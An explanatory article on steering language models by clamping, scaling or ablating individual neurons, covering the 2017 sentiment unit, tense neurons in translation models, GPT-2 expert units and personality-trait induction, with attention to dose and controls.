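# Fixing or amplifying single neurons to steer what a language model writes

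## What it means to fix, amplify or switch off a neuron

A language model is a neural network that produces text, and a neuron (or unit) is one of the many numbers the network computes along the way. Anyone who can run a model on their own computer can fix a neuron at a chosen value, amplify it by making it larger, or switch it off by setting it to zero partway through a computation. The rest of the network then runs as usual, and they can compare the resulting text with what the model normally writes. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work inside, use these interventions to find out what a neuron does. Observation alone isn't enough, because a neuron may have a high value whenever a product review is angry and still have no influence on whether the model writes an angry review.

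*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, 2017) described what became the first famous case, a single neuron that made a network's product reviews positive or negative. That network had 4,096 neurons, and current models have far more. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a public website, holds the replies that Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B gave when each of its 442,368 neurons was pushed in turn.

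### Writing one token at a time

A language model takes in the text so far, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A program picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 160 tokens takes 160 runs. Radford and colleagues' model worked the same way, but with bytes (roughly single characters) instead of tokens.

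Researchers usually keep an intervention on for every word the model generates. Its effects can build up, because each odd word becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one.

### Neurons in an LSTM

The 2017 network was a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, a design that processes text strictly in order. After each byte it passes forward a memory state, a list of numbers with one entry per neuron, which helps to carry a running summary of the text so far. In a standard LSTM each entry changes by this rule:

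new value = f × old value + i × candidate

The network recomputes f, i and the candidate at every step from the latest input and its own previous output. Both f and i lie between 0 and 1. While f stays near 1 and i near 0, a neuron keeps its value almost unchanged, even over a long stretch of text. When f is near 0, the old value disappears.

Clamping a neuron means overwriting its value with the same constant at every step, whatever the input. A single overwrite would usually fade as the update rule mixed in new candidate values. Radford and colleagues clamped their neuron at −1 or 1, the two ends of the scale on which they had measured it.

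### Neurons in a transformer

Almost every current language model is a transformer. For each token, a transformer holds a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer in turn (Qwen3-8B has 36) computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP processes each token's vector separately, and its hidden values are the neurons. Qwen3-8B has 12,288 neurons per layer. In the simplest design, a neuron works in three steps.

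1. It multiplies the entries of the residual stream, after some rescaling, by its own input weights and sums the results.
2. An activation function turns the sum into the neuron's value, a. The classic function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero, so a neuron is often silent.
3. The neuron adds a·v to the residual stream, where v is its output vector.

A neuron's output vector is one column of the down-projection matrix. Training sets this vector, and the input then determines only how much of it the neuron adds to the residual stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) therefore treats a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector". Researchers add steering vectors to the residual stream to change what a model does, so on this view the model has several hundred thousand of them built in.

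Some researchers use the word "neuron" more loosely. In their survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021) count any single dimension of any component's output, which gives the base version of Google's older model BERT 768 neurons at the output of each layer. It still makes sense to keep to MLP values, because an activation function acts on each one separately, which gives those individual numbers a special status (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition*). The entries of the residual stream have no comparable status, because one could transform all the vectors there, adjust the weights to match, and have the same model with completely different entries.

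### The four interventions

If a neuron has the value a at some token, a researcher can clamp that value to a constant c, scale it by a factor k, or add a constant c to it. They can also ablate the neuron, which means removing its contribution by setting its value to zero or to its average over some body of text. The neuron's only output is a·v, so each of these interventions changes the residual stream by the new value minus the old one, times v.

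The table shows the results with c = 10, k = 3 and an average value of 0.5, for a neuron whose current value is 4 and for one that is silent.

| Intervention | New value | Change to the residual stream | Active neuron (a = 4) | Silent neuron (a = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp to c | c | (c − a)·v | +6v | +10v |
| Scale by k | k·a | (k − 1)·a·v | +8v | none |
| Add c | a + c | c·v | +10v | +10v |
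| Ablate to zero | 0 | −a·v | −4v | none |
| Ablate to the average | average | (average − a)·v | −3.5v | +0.5v |

Scaling or zeroing an inactive neuron has no effect. If a neuron responds only to ships and a researcher zeroes it while the model writes a soup recipe, the recipe will not change, and the researcher will learn nothing about how the neuron affects writing about ships. But clamping and adding put the neuron's vector into the residual stream regardless of the text.

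Adding a constant to a neuron's activation shifts every value by the same amount, so the activation still varies with the input. Clamping holds the activation at a fixed value, which removes that variation and can lower the activation. For example, if a neuron's activation would have been 12, clamping it to 10 lowers it by 2.

Terms vary between papers. Sajjad and colleagues use "ablation" for clamping to any fixed value, including zero. Liu (2026), in *Leverage Is Not Reach*, calls clamping "pinning" and adding "injection", and treats them as one operation because both move the residual stream along the direction of v. Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 are exceptions because they rescale the MLP's output before it joins the stream, so raising a neuron's own value moves the stream only up to a limit. Adding c·v directly to the stream avoids that limit.

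### Dose

A value of 10 means little by itself. Output vectors differ in length from neuron to neuron, and the residual stream differs in length between layers and between models. To compare neurons, researchers need the size of the push relative to what it is pushing against:

dose = c·‖v‖ / ‖r‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the output vector and ‖r‖ is the typical length of the residual stream at that layer. Take a stream of length 100. Adding 10 to a neuron whose output vector has length 5 gives a dose of 0.5. The same 10 on a neuron with an output vector of length 1 gives a dose of only 0.1. (For clamping, the size of c − a takes the place of c, which comes to the same thing if the neuron is silent.)

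The ratio matters because, as Liu explains, later computations in a transformer first normalize the stream vector, which discards its length and keeps its direction. An output vector is usually nearly at right angles to the stream, in which case a dose of 0.5 turns the stream by about 27 degrees and a dose of 1 by about 45. At a dose of 10, little would remain except v, but the text collapses well before that, becoming repetitive or meaningless.

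Without this correction, an experiment can't separate the effect of a neuron's direction from the effect of how hard the researcher pushed it. Liu notes that the same neuron can look controllable or merely destructive depending on a magnitude the experimenter chose by convention. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) found a similar problem when comparing whole models. They steered with concept directions rather than neurons. Their direction for Paris, for example, was the average residual stream on sentences about Paris minus a neutral average. Across Qwen3 models of different sizes, the same raw coefficient displaced the stream by 0.12 to 0.27 of its length, with no clear relationship to model size. Larger models appeared easier to steer in raw units, but no significant trend remained once Wu and colleagues measured the push relative to the stream's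 length and chose the layer and strength on a separate set of concepts.

*Neuron Persona Library* picks a dose between 0.5 and 1.25 and solves the formula for the c that each neuron needs to reach it. Its typical length is the median over the tokens of its one prompt, excluding the first token, while Liu measures typical length on generic text at the positions where the model is writing. Doses from the two sources are therefore only roughly comparable.

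### Gated neurons, and what "up" means

Most current models have a more complicated neuron than the three-step one above. It has two sets of input weights, and so computes two weighted sums of the residual stream, x_gate and x_in. In the common SwiGLU version, as Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, set it out, the value is

a = Swish(x_gate) · x_in, where Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

Swish is a smooth version of ReLU. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers, never below about −0.28. With x_gate = 2 and x_in = 3, the neuron's value is about 5.3. If x_in is −3 instead, the value is about −5.3. When x_gate = −2, the gate is nearly closed, and the same two values of x_in give only about −0.7 and 0.7.

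A neuron with a strongly negative value is therefore active, and it adds the negative of its output vector, −v. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that promotes the token "John", both in a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and in one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its gate opens only when its value is negative, so it promotes "John" by adding −v. A researcher who turned this neuron "up" by making its value positive would therefore make "John" less likely.

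Such neurons don't seem to be unusual. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have most of their influence at both ends of their range, above the 97th percentile of their values and below the 3rd.

Gerstner and Schütze built their tool to show text examples for each of the four sign combinations of x_gate and x_in. This helps with neurons such as one in the last layer of the open model OLMo-7B, whose output vector points towards the token "again". Based on its input weights, they expected its values to be mostly positive. But in a sample of about 20 million tokens, 67.7 percent of its values came from a positive x_gate and a negative x_in. This combination makes the value negative and pushes the model away from "again". The next word in those cases was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead". Where "again"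 was a likely next word, as after "once", x_gate and x_in were often both negative, which made the values positive but small, at most 1.58.

Zeroing this neuron should therefore make "again" more likely at most tokens, since removing a negative multiple of v is the same as adding a positive one. Clamping it to 10 would set it to nearly three times the highest value in the sample, 3.48.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025), which covers 12 models, describes many neurons as "double checking", meaning that their two input weight vectors appear to represent the same concept despite being nearly at right angles. Clamping such a neuron sets its activation regardless of the result of either check.

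The sign of a neuron's value is also partly a convention. If you flip the sign of all of a gated neuron's x_in weights and every entry of its output vector v, the neuron's values change sign but the model computes exactly what it did before. "Up" can therefore only mean "along v", and an experiment that pushes in one direction tests only half of what the neuron can do. The *Neuron Persona Library* pushes each neuron in both directions.

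### Neurons with more than one job

A push along v is easiest to interpret if the neuron has one function. Many neurons appear to have several, and researchers call these polysemantic. A well-known example in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation has been superposition, which Elhage and colleagues demonstrated in small networks. An n-dimensional space can hold only n directions at exact right angles, but exponentially many at nearly right angles. A network can therefore store more features (properties of its input) than it has neurons, with some interference, provided that few features are present at once. With five features and two dimensions, their network represented only the two most important when features were common, but all five, arranged as a pentagon, when they were rare. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would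 carry over to real models. If superposition is common there, amplifying one neuron partly activates many features.

In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped to establish this picture, challenged it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he calls a working hypothesis. He argues that researchers misread the classic evidence. He treats the positive and negative sides of a neuron as separate "poles", and estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main function, about 7 percent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. He thinks much of what looks like arbitrary mixing is ordinary growth during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", extended to "diy", and eventually responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He concedes that the percentages depend on the threshold for what counts as one function.

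Tigges and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire, support his view with measurements, though they accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. When they zeroed the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron values in the model's expert layers at each pass, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9 percent. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries of features that many researchers use instead of neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but thinks it would cause too much interference if it were everywhere.

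A sparse set of neurons can still be large. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 percent allowance to 23 models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, from about 14,000 per token in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 286,000 in the largest. Even a neuron with one clear job therefore works alongside thousands of others.

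For interventions, what a neuron adds matters more than what activates it, because a clamp fixes its value regardless of the input. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add directly, and found neurons adding two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their "John" neuron seems polysemantic judging only by the prompts that activate it, which concern a hacking tool and a Gospel, but it adds the same name in both cases.

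## One unit that controlled the sentiment of reviews

Radford and colleagues at OpenAI wanted to know whether a network that learns only to predict the next byte would come to represent something as abstract as sentiment, the positive or negative attitude in a piece of writing. They didn't set out to find a single neuron. Karpathy, Johnson and Li had already described readable LSTM units in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (2015), including some that indicated the position within a line or whether the text was inside a quotation. Unlike a quotation, a bad review isn't marked by any single character.

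### The model

Radford and colleagues trained the network on 82 million Amazon product reviews from 1996 to 2014, about 38 billion bytes of text, without using the star ratings. The network was a multiplicative LSTM with one layer of 4,096 units. In this variant of the LSTM, the current byte changes how the previous state carries over into the next. They chose it because it learned faster than an ordinary LSTM in their trials.

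Four graphics processors took about a month to go through the reviews once. By then the model scored 1.12 bits per byte, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next byte. Guessing evenly among the 256 possible bytes would score 8 bits. A model that always gave the correct byte a probability of about 46 percent would score 1.12.

### From 4,096 units to one

To look for sentiment, Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through the trained network, kept the memory state at the end of each one, and used the tanh function to squeeze every entry into the range from −1 to 1. They then fitted a logistic regression to these states without changing the network. This simple classifier multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and labels the review positive if the total is high enough.

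They chose the weights by minimizing

classification error + λ · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₄₀₉₆|)

The second part is an L1 penalty, and λ sets its strength. Each weight adds to the penalty in proportion to its size, so a unit that contributes little gets a weight of exactly zero. The more common L2 penalty uses squared weights, so it barely penalizes small weights and leaves most units with a little influence.

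The classifier was right 91.8 percent of the time on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. The previous best was 90.2 percent. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the post that announced the work, reports that the classifier needed only 232 labelled sentences to equal that previous best, which had taken 6,920, and only 11 to equal an older network. Eleven examples can't determine thousands of independent weights, so the classifier had to be relying mostly on a few units. When the researchers inspected the weights, they found one unit that tracked sentiment by itself.

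They then tested it on IMDB film reviews, which are much longer. A histogram of the unit's final values had two clearly separated peaks, one for negative reviews and one for positive. A single threshold on this unit classified 92.30 percent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 percent for a classifier using all 4,096 units.

The small gap doesn't quite support Radford and colleagues' inference that almost everything the model retained about sentiment was in this one number. Other units could hold much of the same information, and an L1 penalty gives little weight to units that duplicate one the classifier already uses. When Donnelly and Roegiest (2025) deleted the unit from the classifier's inputs in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, accuracy barely changed. They also found a wider gap on short texts. With the original network, the unit alone scored 88.5 percent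 on the Treebank, about three points less than all the units together.

The unit's value changes as the network reads. Words such as "best" and "horrendous" move it sharply, and it often moves again at the end of a sentence. In one review containing the phrase "got lost in the film", the value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no opinion. Radford and colleagues therefore describe the value as a running estimate of local sentiment. They suspect that on long documents the network's state mostly reflects the last few sentences.

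### Holding the unit at 1 or −1

To test whether the unit also affected writing, Radford and colleagues fixed its value at 1 or −1 for every byte while the model generated reviews. The other 4,095 units continued to update normally. OpenAI's post calls the unit a "direct dial" for sentiment.

The paper prints five random samples for each setting. With the unit at 1, the model praised a pair of trousers and called something the "best hammock ever". Another sample recommended a weapon, but its last sentence called the weapon a "must watch" for men who love chess. A milder sample said only that a product did what it was supposed to do.

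With the unit set to −1, one sample described a blank package with no barcode and called it a waste of time and money. Three others began with approval. One of these opened with "Great little item" but then described the item as hard to put on a crib. Another praised a cover and its fit, then compared part of the cover to garbage and ended with "Very disappointed".

Radford and colleagues acknowledge that the negative samples sometimes contain positive sentences. They suggest that one reason is that the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. An opening like "Great little item" is probably so common in such data that the model can still produce it with the sentiment unit fixed at −1. The unit is one of 4,096 that determine the next byte, so the others can still make a familiar opening likely.

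The same imbalance makes the positive samples weaker evidence than the negative ones. Suppose the model wrote only five-star and one-star reviews, in a ratio of five to one. Without any intervention, five random reviews would all be positive about 40 percent of the time and all negative about once in 7,800 attempts. The real odds are less extreme because many favourable reviews include a complaint, but the samples at −1 still provide most of the evidence for the unit's influence.

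### Why clamping works so well in this network

The first part of the explanation is the loop inside an LSTM. The memory update described earlier is only half of each step. As Carvalho, in *concept neurons*, sets out for a standard LSTM, each unit also computes an output from its memory value c:

h = o × tanh(c)

Here o is another number between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at every step. The network uses the outputs of all its units to predict the next byte, then uses them again at the following step to compute f, i, o and the candidate value for every unit. A multiplicative LSTM first combines the outputs with the current byte, but they still feed into these computations.

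A clamped unit influences the next byte directly and, at the next step, four quantities in each of 4,096 units. Some of those units hold their memory for a long time, so small changes add up. If the clamp adds a constant amount p to another unit's memory at each step, and that unit keeps a fraction f of its old value, the total effect approaches p / (1 − f). With f = 0.99, adding 0.01 per step eventually raises the memory by 1. The increase reaches half that size after about 69 characters.

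The LSTM has one layer, and both the text and the altered state go back into it. In a transformer, a clamped neuron in layer 20 can affect layers 21 and above, for the current token and, through attention, for later tokens. It can affect layers 1 to 20 only through the words the model has already written.

A clamp also prevents later text from changing the unit's value. Without one, a cheerful sentence would raise the value again, and the rest of the review could follow the new mood. The unclamped network's state can change quickly. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of the Treebank's test sentences, the accuracy of the classifier that used all the units fell from 91.8 to 52.2 percent.

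The model's single layer also makes steering easier. Its outputs pass through one matrix to become next-byte predictions, so no later layer can offset the change to the unit before the model outputs a byte. Other units can still counteract the change at the next step.

The training data may matter as much as the architecture. The model learned almost entirely from reviews that expressed an opinion, and everything it wrote imitated them. Sentiment therefore helps to predict what comes next almost everywhere. Radford and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why the model represented sentiment so clearly. It also means that the text nearly always contains an opinion that clamping the unit can change. In a general-purpose model, clamping a neuron for product sentiment would have little effect on a proof or a train timetable.

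They also suggest why sentiment ended up in one unit instead of a mixture of many. Each memory entry in an LSTM has its own f, which may favour storing a long-lasting property in a single entry. But they describe the question as open.

It is less clear which number they overwrote. The caption to the samples refers to the unit's "hidden state", the usual name for the output h, whereas their classifier used the memory value c. The code from Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever, *Generating Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, doesn't settle this, since its documentation covers only using the model to extract features. The loop works the same way in both cases, but the strength of the intervention differs. Setting c to 1 gives tanh(c) ≈ 0.76, which o then reduces further. Setting h to 1 would give it a higher value than the unit can produce by itself, because o and tanh(c) are both below 1.

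### What the demonstration left untested

The evidence that the unit controls writing consists of those ten samples. Radford and colleagues measured how accurately the unit classifies sentiment, but they didn't score any generated text. They could have generated a thousand reviews at each setting and had people or a separate classifier judge them. The paper also has no samples from the unclamped model for comparison, and none at values between −1 and 1 to show whether sentiment changes gradually with the unit's value.

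They also did not clamp random units to the same values as a control. Any clamp in this network feeds into the next step, so holding some other unit at −1 might also have made reviews more negative, or at least stranger. Testing two opposite settings partly makes up for this. If every disturbance made reviews more negative, holding the unit at 1 should have done so too, but those samples are positive. Without a control, however, we can't tell how many of the other 4,095 units would also have shifted sentiment.

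The paper also didn't test whether the model could still write clearly positive and clearly negative reviews with the unit held at zero.

In *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models*, Adelani, Mai and colleagues (2019) later gave a network of the same design 1,000 real reviews from Amazon and 1,000 from Yelp, and had it write 20 new reviews from each review. In one condition they clamped the sentiment unit to 1 or −1 to match the original review's sentiment. They then used a separate classifier, about 96 percent accurate on real reviews, to check whether each new review had the same sentiment as the original.

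| Reviews with the intended sentiment | Amazon | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| No clamp | 63.2% | 71.0% |
| Sentiment unit clamped | 70.7% | 70.1% |

The standard errors are around 1 point, so clamping made a real difference on Amazon reviews but no detectable difference on Yelp reviews. Even with the clamp, about three in ten reviews had the wrong sentiment, so it gave only partial control.

This was a harder test than the original in some ways. The model started from a real review, which already pushed it towards the right sentiment, so clamping the unit could add less. The network also came from a reimplementation of the original, and its unit may have been weaker. Adelani and colleagues don't report positive and negative reviews separately, so the failures could be mostly negative reviews that turned out too friendly, as the 2017 samples would suggest. They also didn't clamp a random unit as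 a control.

Clamping didn't consistently damage the writing. When volunteers rated fluency on a five-point scale, the clamped model scored higher on Amazon reviews (3.47 against 3.21 without the clamp) but lower on Yelp reviews (2.88 against 3.04). In one sample, though, the clamped model wrote twice in a row that the reviewer would never go back to the store.

### Training the network again

A sentiment unit found in only one network might have been an accident of training. In the version of their paper submitted to ICLR 2018, Radford and colleagues trained a second network that differed only in its weight parameterization. Its best unit reached 92.42 percent on IMDB, slightly better than the first network's unit.

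Other groups also found a sentiment unit. NVIDIA retrained the network and published its code as *sentiment discovery*. According to the documentation, the unit emerges early in training. NVIDIA's L1-penalized classifier used 107 units, but one of them alone gave most of the accuracy. Carvalho, a master's student in Freiburg, found a sentiment unit after training an ordinary LSTM half as wide for 22 days. All the scores in this table are for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

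| Network | Units | Reviews in training | Best unit alone | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as measured by Donnelly and Roegiest | 4,096 | 82 million | 88.5% | 91.8% |
| NVIDIA's *sentiment discovery* | 4,096 | 82 million | 86.7% | 91.3% |
| Carvalho | 2,048 | about 65 million | 80% | 84.8% |

The sign of the unit varies between networks. In Carvalho's network, a negative value indicates a positive review, and Donnelly and Roegiest's retrained network was also reversed compared with OpenAI's. The sign is arbitrary for much the same reason as in gated neurons, because flipping the sign of a unit's candidate values and all its outgoing weights leaves the network's predictions unchanged. Anyone who wants to clamp the unit therefore needs to check first which sign indicates positive sentiment.

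The clearest evidence on training data comes from *Finding Semantic Units in Deep Language Models* (Denk, 2018), a bachelor's thesis also from Freiburg. Denk trained LSTMs on 0.2, 2 and 20 million Amazon reviews. With 0.2 million, no sentiment unit developed. Results improved with more reviews, and also as the number of units rose from 1,024 to 2,048 to 4,096. The number of characters the network trained on at a time hardly mattered. Denk's system reached about 87 percent using all units, slightly below the original.

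A larger network did better than the original, at least when all its units were taken together. In *Large Scale Language Modeling*, Puri, Kirby and colleagues (2018) cut the training time to four hours by using 128 graphics processors. They also trained a network with 8,192 units, which scored 93.8 percent on the Treebank.

Denk tried the same method on two other kinds of text. A network trained on 23,220 emails developed a unit that helped to identify spam, though its results were lopsided. For emails, the smallest network had the best unit. A network trained on 57,650 song lyrics developed no unit for happy or sad songs. Its classifier did poorly on mood even when it used every unit, so the network had probably learned little about mood.

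## Experiments that raise chosen neurons to bring out a topic or style

Radford and colleagues found their sentiment unit by inspecting a classifier, and their evidence that it controls writing was ten samples. Most later researchers have been stricter: they choose neurons by a stated rule, raise them and score the output, preferably with a second score for the damage. They have raised anywhere from one neuron to every MLP neuron in a model. The number matters as much as the score, because someone who changes 20,000 neurons and gets an extraverted chatbot can't tell from that what any one of them does.

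### Changing the tense of a translation

*Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (Bau, Belinkov and colleagues, 2019) studies translation systems, where it is fairly clear what a successful intervention should do. If a researcher shifts a tense neuron's activation towards its present-tense value, the verb should change to the present tense and the rest of the sentence should stay the same.

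Bau and colleagues used LSTMs that translated United Nations documents from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian or Spanish. In each model, an encoder reads the English sentence and produces 500 numbers for every word, and a decoder refers to these numbers as it writes the translation. The researchers treated these numbers as the neurons.

The researchers first looked for important neurons without deciding in advance what they should represent. They trained several models on different data and ranked each neuron by its highest correlation with any neuron in another model, expecting separately trained models to learn the same important things. In an English-Spanish model, zeroing the top 50 neurons lowered the BLEU score by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the bottom 50 lowered it by 2 or 3. (BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.) Many of the top neurons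 only tracked a word's position in the sentence, but others responded to parentheses, plural nouns or verb tense. One tense neuron had positive values on present-tense verbs and negative values on past-tense verbs, even irregular ones such as "held". It also responded weakly to plural nouns such as "videos", presumably because of the final "s".

To control a translation, they chose neurons in a different way:

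1. They used software to tag words with a property, such as past or present tense, and to match each English word with its counterpart in the translation.
2. For every neuron, they fitted a simple statistical model that guessed the counterpart's property from the neuron's value at the English word. They ranked the neurons by how well this worked.
3. At each word whose property they wanted to change, they overwrote the values of the top neuron or neurons, and then ran the decoder as usual.
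4. They counted a success if the word's counterpart in the new translation had the desired property.

The value they used in step 3 was

α = μ₁ + β(μ₁ − μ₂)

where μ₁ is the neuron's average value for the property they were changing from, μ₂ is its average for the property they were changing to, and β sets the strength. Suppose a neuron averages −0.2 on past-tense verbs and 0.3 on present-tense ones. With these definitions, turning past into present takes a negative β. A β of −1 gives 0.3, the usual present-tense value, and a β of −2 gives 0.8, well beyond it.

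Unlike the clamp on the sentiment unit, this intervention changes the neuron only at selected input words, before the model writes anything.

For tense, Bau and colleagues needed only one neuron. The table shows what happened to the verbs in the English-Spanish model.

| Intended change | Succeeded | Kept the old tense | Both tenses | No tensed counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past to present | 820 (67%) | 85 (7%) | 9 (1%) | 311 (25%) |
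| Present to past | 1,586 (49%) | 256 (8%) | 30 (1%) | 1,363 (42%) |

The old tense rarely remained, but often no new one replaced it. Bau and colleagues call those cases a partial success. That is a little generous. Automatic word matching makes mistakes and translators sometimes turn verbs into nouns, so some of these verbs would probably have had no tensed counterpart anyway.

Other properties were harder to change. With the top five neurons, the success rate was 37 percent for number (singular or plural) and 21 percent for gender, and adding more neurons didn't help. Bau and colleagues suspect that the model spreads these properties over more neurons. Gender may also be harder to change because most Spanish nouns have a fixed gender, so the model can often change it only by choosing another noun, which is impossible if no suitable synonym exists. When the researchers pushed a gender neuron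 towards the masculine on "The interested parties", "partes" became "partidos", which usually means political parties.

At the best setting for tense, the translations lost about 2 BLEU points. Some of that loss may come from successful tense changes, because a verb correctly switched to the present no longer matches a human translation in the past tense.

More extreme values damaged the output more. Setting a number neuron to 0.125 turned "Las partes interesadas" into "La parte interesada", with the article and adjective changed to match. At 0.5 the model wrote "Gran útil" ("great useful"), which is singular but meaningless. In some other languages, the researchers used values much further from zero to change the tense of an example sentence, −20 for French and −50 for Chinese. An LSTM's outputs normally lie between −1 and 1, so these neurons could never reach such values by themselves.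 In Chinese, whose verbs don't mark tense, the model added an expression for an action in progress.

Bau and colleagues did not overwrite random neurons for comparison. Success in both directions partly makes up for that, as it does with the sentiment unit.

### Expert units in GPT-2

Suau, Zappella and Apostoloff (2022), in *Self-conditioning Pre-Trained Language Models*, moved from translation to free writing, and from LSTMs to transformers. They worked at Apple with GPT-2, a model OpenAI had released in 2019, and wanted a method for any concept that someone could illustrate with example sentences. They looked for "expert units", meaning units whose values reveal whether a sentence contains the concept. Suau and colleagues found and used them in four steps:

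1. They collected 100 to 1,000 sentences that contained the concept and a larger set that didn't. The sentences came from Wikipedia with labels for word meanings, so lead the metal and a lead in a race counted as different concepts.
2. They ran the sentences through the model and recorded each unit's highest value in each sentence.
3. They scored every unit by its average precision, a measure of how well its values separate the two sets.
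4. They clamped the k best units while the model wrote. Each unit's constant was its average value from step 2 over the sentences containing the concept.

To compute a unit's average precision, researchers sort the sentences by the unit's value, from highest to lowest. For each sentence that contains the concept, they find the share of sentences up to and including that one that contain it, then average those shares. The score is 1 if every sentence with the concept ranks above every sentence without it. If the first, second and fourth of five sentences are about birds, the shares are 1, 1 and 0.75, and the average precision is about 0.92.

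Step 4 imitates an input that contains the concept, but it exaggerates the unit's activation because the clamped value is an average of each sentence's highest value. A bird unit might reach 4 at "sparrow" and stay near zero at most other words, but the clamp would hold it near 4 even at "the" and "of".

To strengthen the effect, Suau and colleagues clamped more units instead of raising the same ones further. In their best-known example, they prompted GPT-2 Large with "Once upon a time" and clamped units for the concept of a bird. With 40 units, the model mentioned a horse but no birds. With 60, it wrote about an invasion of house sparrows, and with 80, about ancestors who rode on "chicken-like air wings". With 200, it repeated the word "bird" over and over. They printed only one sample at each setting, so these numbers show a trend, not exact thresholds.

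The 200 units were under 0.05 percent of the 414,720 that Suau and colleagues examined. That total includes the outputs of attention layers and other parts of the network. In GPT-2's design, only four ninths of the total, about 184,000, correspond to MLP neurons.

The method worked better for concepts that had better detectors. For smoke, gold and retirement, the best unit had an average precision above 0.998, and with 60 units raised, the model included each concept in a news story about unicorns in the Andes. For "work", the best unit reached only 0.85. With 40 units raised, the model didn't mention work, and with 70 or 100 it did so only in broken sentences.

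#### Counting pronouns

In the paper's most careful measurement, Suau and colleagues tested how many units it took to make "she" and "her" as likely as "he" and "his". They had the smaller GPT-2 Medium write 100 continuations of each of 1,037 openings, such as "The nurse said that", at every strength.

The median number of units that had to be raised to balance an opening was about 15 for "woman" units and about 4 for "man" units. A single unit was enough in at least a tenth of the openings. Those openings were probably close to balance already, since the number of units needed rose with the model's initial bias (the correlation was 0.81 for "woman" and 0.65 for "man"). Most openings about nurses needed more than 20 "man" units.

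Suau and colleagues measured text quality with perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. At the point of balance, their method's median perplexity was 69.5 for "woman" and 64.6 for "man". The medians were 85.4 and 83.3 for FUDGE, which adjusts the model's output probabilities with a separate classifier, and far worse, at 288 and 262, for PPLM-BoW, which shifts the model's internal state towards chosen words. The researchers gave both rival methods only a single target word, and they accept that a longer word list might have improved the results.

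As a rough control, they also clamped lower-ranked and randomly chosen units. For the nurse opening, clamping the top 30 units made "he" more likely than clamping any of the lower-ranked groups of 30, and more likely than the average for ten random sets of 30. The ranking therefore picks out useful units, but the comparison doesn't control for how far each unit is moved. The method sets each unit to its own average for the concept, so a unit that hardly responds to men probably moves less from its usual value than an expert unit does.

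Suau and colleagues also tried setting expert units to zero, and found that this was not an effective way to remove a concept.

One weakness is that average precision measures only what a unit responds to, not what it adds to the residual stream. A unit could detect birds perfectly while its output vector pushes the model towards some other word, or away from birds. Clamping dozens of units at once makes it more likely that some of them promote the concept, which may be one reason the method usually needed so many.

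### Personality traits and lost arithmetic

At the machine learning conference ICLR 2025, Deng and colleagues presented neuron-based personality trait induction (NPTI) for chat models. The method targets the "Big Five" traits that psychologists use to describe personality, such as extraversion and openness. It measures how often each MLP neuron is active when the model expresses a high or a low level of a trait, then changes the neurons for which the two frequencies differ.

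In *DPN-LE*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied NPTI to Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The method changed between 10,000 and 32,000 neurons for each trait and direction. The average was about 21,700, or nearly 5 percent of the model's MLP neurons.

NPTI did very well on the usual measures. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as a judge, gave its text 9.43 out of 10 for expressing the intended trait and 9.86 for fluency. Zheng and colleagues also tested the model on school mathematics problems. It solved 75.4 percent of them when unaltered, but its score fell by an average of 16 points when they raised a trait and 41 points when they lowered one. With openness lowered, it solved about 9 percent. The fluency score did not reveal this loss because the text still read well.

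Zheng and colleagues conclude that many of these neurons serve general abilities as well as personality. That is plausible, but the drop in scores is indirect evidence. Changing 20,000 neurons at once might disrupt arithmetic even if few of them are normally used for it. A model imitating an incurious person might also write less careful solutions. Changing the same number of randomly chosen neurons by similar amounts would help rule out the first explanation.

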